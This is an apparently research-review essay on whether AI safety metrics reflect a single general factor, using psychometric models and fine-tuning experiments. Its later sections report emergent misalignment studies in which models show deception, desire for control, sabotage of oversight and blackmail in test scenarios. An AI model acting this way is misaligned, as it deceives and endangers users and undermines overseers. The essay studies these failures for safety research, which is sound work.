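The psychologist Godfrey Thomson realized by 1914 that Spearman's data could be explained without a general factor. In his model, the mind has many small, independent components, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. For AI models, the bonds might be habits such as noticing a harmful word or checking a claim before repeating it.

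Suppose there are n bonds, each with a variance of 1, and a test score is the sum of the bonds that the test uses. If test i uses a share p_i of the bonds, its variance is n p_i. Tests i and j have about n p_i p_j bonds in common, and that number is their covariance. Their correlation is therefore:

r_ij = n p_i p_j / √(n p_i × n p_j) = √p_i × √p_j

This is the one-factor rule with a loading of √p_i. Tests that use 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the bonds have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so their correlations match the original four-metric table and pass every tetrad test.

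With enough bonds, the match is as close as one likes. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests that the expected scores themselves might distinguish the theories. In a factor model with fewer factors than tests, the expected scores lie in a space with one dimension per factor, while a model with many bonds has no such limit. But this test would require separating the expected scores from noise. And if each safety metric also has stable variance of its own, the factor model would lose this limit too.

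Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to Thomson's theory. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although a narrow test should use few bonds. Second, some closely related tests, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly. Third, brain damage can impair one ability and spare others, although overlapping bonds should spread the damage across many abilities.

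These objections are not decisive. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) doubt that the empirical claims behind them are robust. They also note that a newer version of the theory can predict specific patterns of correlation between tests. If bonds come in groups instead of being sampled at random from one pool, damage to one group could also have narrow effects.

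Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, after *A dynamical model of general intelligence* had repeated the objections to it. They generalized the theory to produce several factors and argued that it could compete with Spearman's statistically and biologically. But in *Measuring mental capacity*, a later paper on how to fit the model, Bartholomew and two co-authors stress that the two theories describe very different brains.

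In *A gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) replies that Thomson never claimed to describe how the mind physically works, and that his model amounts to a restatement of Spearman's ideas. The algebra partly supports this, because the sum of all the bonds correlates with each test at √p_i, exactly as a general factor would. But the sum is only a total of separate bonds, and training that strengthens one bond improves scores only on the tests that use it. The two theories therefore make different predictions about training, even though they predict the same correlations.

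### Behaviours that strengthen one another

*A dynamical model of general intelligence* borrows its mathematics from ecology, where species can help one another grow. Each ability x_i grows towards a limit K_i that depends on the person's biology and environment, and other abilities speed up its growth:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

Here a_i is the speed of growth and M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. Setting the growth to zero gives the level at which each ability settles:

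x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities. The limits K_i were unrelated to one another, and every M_ij was 0.05. Solving the 16 equations shows that each ability is proportional to its own limit plus 0.2 times the sum of all 16 limits. That shared sum makes every pair of abilities correlate at 0.51, and a single factor with loadings of 0.71 fits perfectly. When the researchers removed the mutual influence, the correlations disappeared.

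A different pattern of influence produces narrower factors in addition to a general one. The researchers divided the abilities into groups of four and set the influences to 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between them. A model with four group factors and a general factor then fitted the simulated scores well, while models with one, two or three factors did not.

Some versions of the theory fail the tetrad tests. Suppose four behaviours form a circle in which a one-unit increase in each directly raises only the next, by half a unit. Neighbouring behaviours then correlate at 0.59 and opposite ones at 0.47, so the three tetrad products are 0.35, 0.22 and 0.35. Correlations can therefore rule out some networks of influence, but not one in which every behaviour helps every other equally.

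Gilles Gignac objected that it would be a remarkable coincidence if mutual influences took exactly the form a single factor can summarize. He expected them to leave positive correlations that the factor doesn't explain, but found none in several datasets. He also argued that correlations produced by growth should start low, whereas the general factor is already stable from about age three. van der Maas and colleagues cite a rebuttal that rejects his main premise. The simulated case with equal influences at least shows that leftover correlations need not occur.

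For AI, the limits K_i could represent how much work a developer puts into each behaviour separately. Developers save copies of a model during training, so researchers could measure the correlations across many models early in training and again later. Correlations that grew during training would be consistent with the behaviours influencing each other, although a developer who trained for every behaviour at once could produce the same trend.

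### A causal graph for capability benchmarks

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a causal graph of AI models' latent capabilities. They used 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and the same six benchmarks as *AI Cartography*. The first three principal components explained 76%, 15% and 6% of the variance.

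Although the first component was dominant, the models did not all share one structure. The researchers identified the base model for 3,360 entries and repeated the analysis within each of the eight most common. The first component's share ranged from 63% among versions of Qwen2.5-14B to 91% among versions of Gemma-2-9B. The space spanned by the first three components was nearly the same for five base models, but clearly different for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

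These differences also affected prediction. The researchers hid some scores of Qwen2.5-14B versions and estimated them from either the whole leaderboard or only other Qwen2.5-14B versions. The smaller dataset usually gave better estimates. For example, with three benchmarks (IFEval, BBH and GPQA) fully observed, it reduced the typical error from 12.4 to 7.0.

#### How the algorithm uses differences between base models

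The researchers' algorithm, Hierarchical Component Analysis, assumes that the same latent capabilities determine benchmark scores in the same way for every base model included. It also assumes that these capabilities have the same causal order in every base model, with earlier ones able to affect later ones, but that the strengths of the effects differ. Each capability is also assumed to have its own independent source of variation, such as fine-tuning that targets it.

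The algorithm works in three steps:

1. For each base model, use independent component analysis to find the combinations of benchmark scores that recover the independent sources. Correlations can't do this, because many rotations of the factors fit them equally well. This method also uses the shape of the distributions, so it requires sources that aren't normally distributed.
2. Compare those combinations across base models. The first capability has no causes among the others, so its source should be the same combination of benchmarks everywhere, apart from scale. The second source is the second capability minus the effect of the first, and that effect varies between base models. Once the algorithm removes the part that lies along the first combination, what remains should point in the same direction for every base model.
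3. Try every ordering of the sources, which means 1,296 combinations for three sources and four base models. Keep the one that leaves the sources closest to independent.

The second step depends on differences between base models. If the first capability affected the second equally in all of them, both sources would be the same combinations in every model, and there would be no way to tell which capability came first. The method therefore needs at least as many base models as capabilities.

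#### What the researchers found

The best fit came from four base models, after the researchers excluded Qwen2-7B. The inexactness score, which measures how far the sources depart from independence, was 0.04, where zero is a perfect fit. The first capability closely tracked the reasoning benchmark BBH, the second tracked the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, and the third was almost identical to the MATH score. The table gives the estimated effect of a one-unit increase in one capability on another.

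| Base model | Reasoning on instruction following | Instruction following on mathematics | Reasoning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | 0.54 | −0.22 |

The researchers interpret this as a chain from general reasoning through instruction following to mathematics. Following instructions could plausibly raise a mathematics score, because a correct answer in the wrong format may not count.

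In a small experiment, they also fine-tuned three models on instruction-following data. The IFEval scores of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B rose by 38, 17 and 19 percentage points. According to the estimated effects, each model should have gained 9 to 10 points in mathematics. The actual gains were 0, 5 and 3 points, so the two Qwen results have the right sign, but all three are well below the prediction.

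#### How well the causal reading holds up

The algorithm assumes much of the graph. It allows every earlier capability to affect every later one and then estimates the strength of each effect, so it can't detect when two capabilities merely share a hidden cause. It also rules out loops, so it can't test whether capabilities strengthen one another. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a causal relationship between every two capabilities is restrictive.

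Even with unlimited data, the method identifies each capability only up to a mixture with the earlier ones. The researchers chose the mixtures that best matched individual benchmarks, so the close match to BBH and IFEval partly results from that choice. The instruction-following factor also gives the mathematics score a weight of 0.77, compared with 0.93 for IFEval. Its relationship with the mathematics factor is therefore weaker evidence that following instructions helps with mathematics than the labels suggest.

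The method assumes that fine-tuning varies the sources independently. A developer who trains on instructions and mathematics together breaks this assumption, and comparing versions of the same base model doesn't remove the problem. The researchers raise a similar concern about their separate estimates of fine-tuning's average effect (+13.9 points on IFEval and −4.4 on MMLU-Pro). Those estimates would be biased if, for instance, people chose Qwen models more often for mathematical work.

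The graph also changed with the sample. When the researchers added two smaller base models, with 65 and 94 versions, the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and specialized skills. The effect of instruction following on mathematics remained but was weaker for the Llama models. When they instead removed versions that scored worse than their base model, the inexactness rose from 0.04 to 0.13. The estimated effect of reasoning on instruction following fell from 2.76 to 0.59 for Llama-3-8B, and from 1.70 to −0.18 for Qwen2.5-14B.

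Results on other benchmarks are harder to interpret. On an older version of the leaderboard, the first capability tracked TruthfulQA and came before reasoning and mathematics. On three mathematics tests, the algorithm placed college mathematics before elementary and high-school mathematics, an order the researchers call counterintuitive.

The evidence that base models differ in structure is stronger than the evidence for any particular causal arrow, because it needs fewer assumptions and because accounting for those differences also improved the prediction of hidden scores. For safety metrics, an analyst could start with the same comparison by checking whether versions of one base model yield similar factors to versions of another.

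## Testing the factor by intervening on models

The same correlations can arise from a single cause, many overlapping causes, or behaviours that strengthen one another. These explanations imply different results when someone changes an AI model. If every outside influence acts through one factor, training that improves one behaviour must also improve the others, by amounts that can be predicted from the loadings.

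### Predicting one shift from another

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt turned this prediction into a test. A score on metric i is λ_i η + ε_i. Under the structural interpretation, a treatment changes η but not the errors, so a treatment that raises the average η by δ raises the average score by λ_i δ. Dividing each metric's shift by its loading must therefore give the same number:

shift_i / λ_i = shift_j / λ_j = δ

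Suppose refusal has a loading of 0.9, acceptance of correction has a loading of 0.6, and training raises refusal by 0.45 standard deviations. If the training works only through the factor, the factor must have risen by 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, so acceptance of correction should rise by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If it rises by only 0.02, the training can't have worked through the factor alone.

A result of 0.02 counts more strongly against the claim when the measurements are more precise. To compare the two shifts, we can multiply each by the other metric's loading and subtract, which gives 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.252. If each shift has an independent standard error of 0.05, this difference is 4.7 standard errors from zero. If the standard errors are 0.2, the difference is only 1.2 standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance.

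The equation must hold for any variable outside the set of metrics, not only for randomized treatments. For example, a researcher could compare the safety scores of AI models that later caused a harmful incident with those of models that didn't. The differences should be proportional to the loadings even if something else, such as the number of users, affects both the factor and the incidents.

### The two test statistics

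VanderWeele and Vansteelandt propose two statistics for comparing d metrics across p groups, such as a control group and several treatment groups. Each statistic measures how far the observed group averages are from the closest set of averages that satisfies the equation, relative to sampling error.

The first statistic, T₀, uses loadings estimated from the correlations. It requires that:

average of metric i in group z = γ_i + λ_i δ_z

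Here γ_i (gamma) is the metric's average in the reference group, and δ_z is the difference between the factor's level in group z and its level in the reference group. If the structural interpretation is correct and the sample is large, T₀ follows a chi-square distribution with (d − 1)(p − 1) degrees of freedom. This is the number of observed shifts, d(p − 1), minus the p − 1 values of δ that the test estimates from them.

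T₀ needs at least three metrics, because two metrics provide only one correlation, which is not enough to estimate two loadings. It also assumes that the metrics' errors are independent. A shared grader could correlate those errors, which could distort the loadings and make the test reject a correct structural interpretation.

The second statistic, T₁, replaces the loadings with unknown sensitivities α_i, which it estimates from the shifts. It needs at least two metrics and three groups. Estimating the ratios between the sensitivities uses d − 1 further degrees of freedom, which leaves (d − 1)(p − 2).

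Suppose one kind of training raises refusal by 0.45 and correction by 0.30, while another raises them by 0.15 and 0.10. The ratio of the refusal increase to the correction increase is 1.5 both times, as T₁ requires. If the second had raised correction by 0.40 instead, the ratios would differ and the structural interpretation would fail.

T₁ does not require the assumption about errors, but it checks less. Two treatments that both raised correction three times as much as refusal would pass, although the loadings predict a larger rise in refusal. A researcher with enough metrics and groups should therefore report both statistics.

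Both tests also assume a large sample of independent cases from the same population. Related AI models are not independent, and a dozen base models are too few for the chi-square approximation to be reliable.

### A well-regarded scale that failed

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the tests to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-question survey with a high Cronbach's alpha and a strong first factor. In a sample of 12,135 people, they compared the earlier answers of those who died within four years with the answers of those who survived. With five questions and two groups, T₀ had 4 degrees of freedom. Its value was 57.25. A value that large would occur in about one in 100 billion samples if the structural interpretation were correct.

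An earlier analysis of the same survey suggests where the interpretation failed. On four of the questions, people who reported greater satisfaction had a 15% to 28% lower risk of death. On the fifth, whether they would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over, the difference was only 2%.

For the second test, the researchers formed four groups by combining survival with earlier exercise. The result, T₁ = 141.73 on 8 degrees of freedom among 10,362 people, did not depend on the estimated loadings. They still consider the scale a useful summary of life satisfaction, but they reject the idea that one underlying variable, with uniform effects on outcomes, explains the scale's relationship to mortality.

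### What passing the test would show

Passing the test supports the structural interpretation but does not prove it. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt suggest that a researcher might accept the interpretation as a reasonable approximation after it passes tests with many different treatments and outcomes.

A single pass can also occur without a single cause. In Thomson's model, each test draws on a share p_i of n small bonds. If training strengthens every bond equally, a test's raw score rises in proportion to n p_i. Its standard deviation is √(n p_i), so its standardized score rises in proportion to √p_i, which is its loading. The shifts are therefore exactly proportional to the loadings, even though training changed many separate bonds.

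Narrow treatments are therefore more informative than broad ones. Suppose the correction test uses 36% of the bonds, which gives it a loading of 0.6, and training strengthens only those bonds. The other metrics would still rise in proportion to their loadings, because each uses some of the same bonds. But their shifts, divided by their loadings, would be only 36% as large as the correction test's. If training raised a single factor instead, this ratio would be the same for every metric.

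Taken literally, the structural interpretation is almost certainly false for AI, because a developer can raise a model's refusal score without affecting its truthfulness by adding a filter that blocks harmful answers. A useful claim has to specify before the test which treatments it covers, such as fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour.

Treatments that bypass the factor can also change the factor structure. Suppose half of all developers adopt a technique that directly raises refusal and jailbreak resistance by one standard deviation each. In the earlier four-metric example, the correlation between those two metrics would rise from 0.63 to 0.70, while their correlations with truthfulness and correction would fall by about a tenth. A one-factor model that had fitted perfectly before the change would no longer fit.

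### A design for AI models

Researchers can copy an AI model exactly and train each copy differently, which psychologists can't do with people. A test of the structural interpretation could work as follows:

1. Estimate the loadings from a table of existing AI models that excludes the copies to be trained.
2. Choose base models from different families, and make several copies of each.
3. Prepare several narrow training sets, such as one each for refusal, honesty, privacy and accepting correction. Add a neutral set with the same number, length and format of examples.
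4. Randomly assign the copies of each base model to the training sets, and vary the random seed.
5. Measure every metric before and after training, with graders who don't know which training a copy received.
6. Subtract the neutral copy's change from each trained copy's change. Divide the result by the metric's standard deviation across the models in step 1, then by its loading.
7. Check whether the results agree across metrics for each training set, and resample whole base models to estimate the uncertainty.

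With eight metrics and five training groups, including the neutral one, T₀ would have 28 degrees of freedom and T₁ would have 21. Because there are few base models, the researchers should simulate both statistics under the structural interpretation to find the right thresholds.

The table shows two possible outcomes of refusal training:

| Metric | Loading | Shift, first outcome | Implied change in factor | Shift, second outcome | Implied change in factor |
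|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Truthfulness | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Resistance | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Correction | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

All four metrics improve in both outcomes, so a report that "refusal training improved every safety metric" would be true of either, but a single factor predicts only the first outcome.

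Comparing each copy with its own base model removes the stable differences between models, so this experiment may need fewer models than a factor analysis. If the shifts vary independently across base models with a standard deviation of 0.3, then with 12 base models the discrepancy between refusal and correction in the second outcome would be about 2.7 standard errors from zero. The analysis also has to include the uncertainty in the loadings.

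Two findings show why the neutral training set and the choice of tests matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to repair misaligned models almost immediately, but differences in response length largely explained the effect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations seemed aligned on standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned coding. Each metric therefore needs some prompts that resemble the training data and some that don't.

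### The closest published experiment

No published study appears to have compared the shifts caused by training with loadings estimated from a table of safety metrics. The closest study is *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether bad behaviour in one domain rises at a fixed rate with bad behaviour in another.

The researchers fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings, then measured how often the same behaviour appeared in other domains. Before comparing these rates, they applied the probit transformation, which converts a percentage to the matching point on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

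If both transformed rates depend on one factor, plotting them against each other should give a straight line whose slope is the ratio of their sensitivities to that factor. The slope should stay the same however training changes the factor. When the researchers trained all of a model's layers, straight lines explained at least 90% of the variance in 14 pairs of domains. Changing weight decay or the number of trainable parameters moved the slope by at most 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B.

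The slope depended on which layers were trained. When models were trained on unsafe medical advice, a one-unit rise in the transformed medical rate came with a rise of 0.63 in unsafe do-it-yourself advice if only the first three layers were trained, and 0.37 if only the last three were. Training the last layers gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice. T₁ would detect this kind of change in ratio. For sycophancy, training either set of layers produced nearly the same line, as one factor would predict.

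Reversing the training domain provides another check. Training OLMo-3-7B on medicine gave a slope of 0.82 from medicine to sports, while training it on sports gave a slope of 0.16 from sports to medicine. If a single factor explained both changes, the slopes would be reciprocals and their product would be 1, but it is 0.13. Noise lowers fitted slopes, so it may explain part of the gap. A simple explanation for the rest is that each training set changes its own domain directly as well as through something the domains share.

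These metrics are also much more alike than metrics of refusal, honesty and privacy are. If metrics of unsafe advice about medicine and home repairs don't keep a fixed ratio to each other, metrics of different behaviours are even less likely to.

### Emergent misalignment

Some of the best-known evidence for a general alignment property comes from emergent misalignment, in which training an AI model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, while a version trained on secure code did not. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team selected after seeing the results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

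Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. Training GPT-4o on insecure code worsened all the scores they measured, but by very different amounts. The table compares the model trained on insecure code with the one trained on secure code. The last column uses logits because the refusal scores are near their ceiling.

| Test | Secure code | Insecure code | Fall in percentage points | Fall in logits |
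|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 1.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.0% | 63.5% | 19.5 | 1.03 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 98.1% | 0.96 | 0.65 |

The effect on deception looks 24 times as large as the effect on refusal in percentage points, but only about 1.5 times as large in logits. The smaller ratio could match a difference in loadings. The refusal estimate is very imprecise, since a change of 0.96 points on a test of about 300 prompts is only three answers. The experiment shows broad transfer, but it can't establish whether the shifts fit one factor.

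The effect also varied between questions within a single test. Alignment scores fell by 32.1 points on the question "What is your wish?" but by only 2.1 on a question about a user who has had enough of her husband. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly misaligned with both random seeds. Of the 15 training runs that showed a significant decline in alignment or truthfulness, only five showed both. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the two kinds of harm are partly independent, but the count alone is weak evidence for this. If both behaviours had worsened in every run, and each test had independently detected the change half the time, a third of the runs with a detected decline would still have shown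 both, the same proportion as observed.

Results from two training sets are harder to reconcile with one factor. After training on insecure code, truthfulness declined significantly in 13 runs and alignment in seven. After training on reckless medical advice, alignment declined in all 12 models and truthfulness in seven. If both tests measured one factor, the more sensitive test should detect more declines after either kind of training. Instead, the order reversed, probably because the alignment test's questions are about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the medical training.

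The timing of the changes also differed. Truthfulness usually fell as the models learned to write insecure code, with an average correlation of 0.62 between the decline and progress on the task. For alignment, the average correlation was only 0.07, because the decline often came after the model had nearly mastered the task. If a single factor drove both scores, they would move together throughout training.

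### Persona features

The experiments so far measured only behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for a mechanism inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned each copy of the model on 6,000 wrong answers from one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and found broad misalignment in every case.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most and added each to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The change in its activity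 also perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones.

This is direct evidence that one internal feature can influence many behaviours, which correlations between scores can't provide. But Wang and colleagues also found nine other features that could produce misalignment. The toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Two features with different effects are inconsistent with a single factor behind all the behaviours.

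The type of misbehavior also varied with the training set. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Training on subtle errors led to fewer illegal recommendations than training on obvious errors. In a separate experiment, training that rewarded cheating on real coding problems increased deception and sabotage of oversight but produced no misalignment on the main test.

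Subtracting the toxic persona almost eliminated misalignment after training on insecure code but not after training on bad legal information, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research. The shared feature seems to explain much of the effect of some training sets but less of the effect of others.

Repairing the models gave a similar result. After just 120 examples of secure code, the misalignment rate of the model trained on insecure code fell from about 15% to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5%, so beneficial training also transferred broadly. But the model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and some other misbehaviours didn't fully return to their original levels.

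### Why broad misalignment is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that training on different harmful datasets leads to the same internal direction of general misalignment. They then trained a model to misbehave in only one domain by adding a penalty for changing its answers elsewhere, which suggests that bad behaviour tends to spread but does not have to.

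In preliminary results, ordinary training on bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Training with the penalty produced a model that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. So medical advice can change without the other behaviours, which contradicts the structural interpretation for this kind of training.

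Soligo and colleagues nevertheless found that the general version was easier to learn. It fitted the training data better and was more robust when they disturbed the model's parameters. When they removed the penalty and continued training the narrow model, it became generally misaligned. This suggests that correlations between safety behaviours could arise because ordinary training favours general solutions, and that developers can separate the behaviours if they try.

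### Does alignment training transfer?

Training intended to improve alignment has had similarly mixed results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied scenarios in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

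Training on a dataset 1/28 the size, in which Claude advised users who faced ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement. Claude did not face a dilemma or take any actions itself in these conversations. The model trained on this advice also did better on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour than the models trained on scenarios like the test. Training on such scenarios did not reduce misalignment on the held-out audit measures.

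Under a one-factor model, two treatments with the same effect on one metric must have the same effect on every other metric. These two treatments had similar effects on the test scenarios but different effects on the audit, so at least one of them did not act through the factor alone. The advice training is more likely to have changed something general. To show that it changed a single factor, the researchers would need to compare its effects on many separate behaviours with those behaviours' loadings on the factor.

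The same team also trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This result and the OpenAI experiment in which health training improved 17 of 19 unrelated evaluations show that some alignment training transfers widely.

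Such transfer may not be typical. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This can be true alongside the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who studied techniques they had singled out because they generalized well. If narrow effects are the norm, an improvement in one safety score will usually be weak evidence that the others have improved.

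A more complete test is already practical. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, one failure at a time. The best methods significantly reduced the failure they targeted and worked on a held-out benchmark. Measuring all ten failures after each kind of training, and adding a neutral group, would give T₁ 81 degrees of freedom. The results would show, for example, whether training against deception reduces sycophancy by the amount one factor predicts.

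### Differences between models and changes within one

A factor can fit perfectly across AI models without operating inside any one of them, as Borsboom and colleagues argued about people. In *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004), the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that differences between people have the same structure as changes within one person only if everyone follows the same statistical model and that model stays the same over time. He borrowed the idea from physics, where a process that meets such conditions is called ergodic.

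Suppose three developers have safety budgets of 10, 20 and 30 units, and each divides its budget equally between refusal and honesty. If each unit adds one point, their models score 5, 10 and 15 on both metrics. The metrics correlate perfectly across models, and one factor, the size of the developer's budget, explains the correlation. But that factor is not inside the model. If the second developer moves one unit from honesty to refusal, its model scores 11 on refusal and 9 on honesty, so improving one behaviour within the model makes the other worse.

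AI models are unlikely to meet either of Molenaar's conditions. Jin and colleagues analysed public leaderboard data and found that versions of different base models have different capability structures, so the models don't all follow the same pattern. Training also changes a model over time. In some of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, truthfulness declined before alignment, which suggests that the relationship between behaviours can change during training.

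A mechanism inside every model can also fail to appear as a factor across models. Suppose all released models contain a toxic persona feature and developers suppress it equally well. Activating it in any of these models would worsen many behaviours at once, but a factor analysis would not detect it because it would explain none of the differences between their scores. Emergent misalignment therefore can't confirm that a factor found across released models is alignment, and a shared mechanism could exist even if no such factor is found.

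Researchers could study the structure within one model by training many copies of it on different data and factor-analysing the changes in their scores. They could then compare the loadings with those from independently developed models, and repeat the comparison for several base models. If the loadings matched, the same factor might explain both how models differ and how they respond to training. If they didn't, a safety score could still help someone choose between released models, but it would be a poor predictor of what further training would change.

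## What analyses of capability benchmarks have found

Researchers applied factor analysis to capability benchmarks before safety benchmarks, and they had far more capability scores to work with. Most of these studies found one dominant dimension, but the number of factors they reported ranges from one to eight.

### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. They used the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, to choose the number of factors and found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, and together the factors explained 82% of the variance.

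The three-factor model fitted poorly (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), although a Bayesian analysis grouped the tasks in much the same way. Much of the evidence for separating the reasoning and language-modelling factors comes from one model family, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Two versions of InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for nearly four fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores. A third, much smaller InstructGPT model accounts for more than half of the variance in the language-modelling scores.

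In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on their 12 tests had a mean correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human ability. Nine of the 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, which probably raised the mean correlation.

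Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly. The planned structure, with four group factors under a general one, produced negative error variances, which are impossible. The final model had a general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and three correlations between errors. It fitted much better (CFI 0.984, RMSEA 0.089), and its general factor explained 66% of the variance. Because this structure was chosen after the data had been examined, its good fit is weaker evidence than it would be for a structure chosen in advance. Two larger samples gave similar results, but both included most of the AI models from the original sample.

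Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, were more interested in prediction than in explanation. They analyzed 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. They then related each component to training compute:

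S_m ≈ θ_f log(C_m) + ν_f

Here S_m is model m's score on the component and C_m is the compute used to train it. The slope θ_f and the starting level ν_f differ between families. Within each family, this line explained more than 90% of the variance in the first component.

Ruan and colleagues also used the components to predict performance on harder tasks. With data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks. Programming ability contributed most to that prediction, so averaging all the benchmarks would have lost useful information.

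### Indices, skills and model size

The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models can be placed on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, the scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the index assumes that capability has a single dimension, its existence is not evidence for that assumption.

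Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine what the single number leaves out. The first component explained about half of the variance in the data behind the index and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second component, which was only borderline significant in parallel analysis, gave positive weights to tests of agents and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on the second component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

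This second component probably reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic work more than a universal division between abilities. The analysis also included models with as few as eight scores and estimated their missing scores from the most similar cases in the data, which could have made the models look more alike than they are.

Maimon and colleagues found eight factors, the most of any analysis here, using 60 models and 44 tasks. These ranged from everyday language understanding to graduate-level reasoning. To choose the number of factors, they combined the eigenvalue-above-one rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. The eigenvalue rule offers little protection against chance here, since it would keep about 18 factors in a table of random scores of this size.

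All eight factors reappeared in nearly the same form when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random. But this stability doesn't show that each factor is a distinct skill. For example, no task loaded above 0.38 on the factor they named "social and ethical judgment".

The researchers could still use the factors to estimate a new model's results on all 44 tasks from its scores on 12, with low error for 19 of 20 held-out models. But the factors offered no advantage for producing a single overall score. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores correlated at 0.73 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between models' answers, while a plain average of the task scores correlated at about 0.86.

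Kearns proposed the structured capabilities model, which combines factor analysis with scaling laws. Each latent capability depends on model size:

capability_k = w_k log(n) + residual

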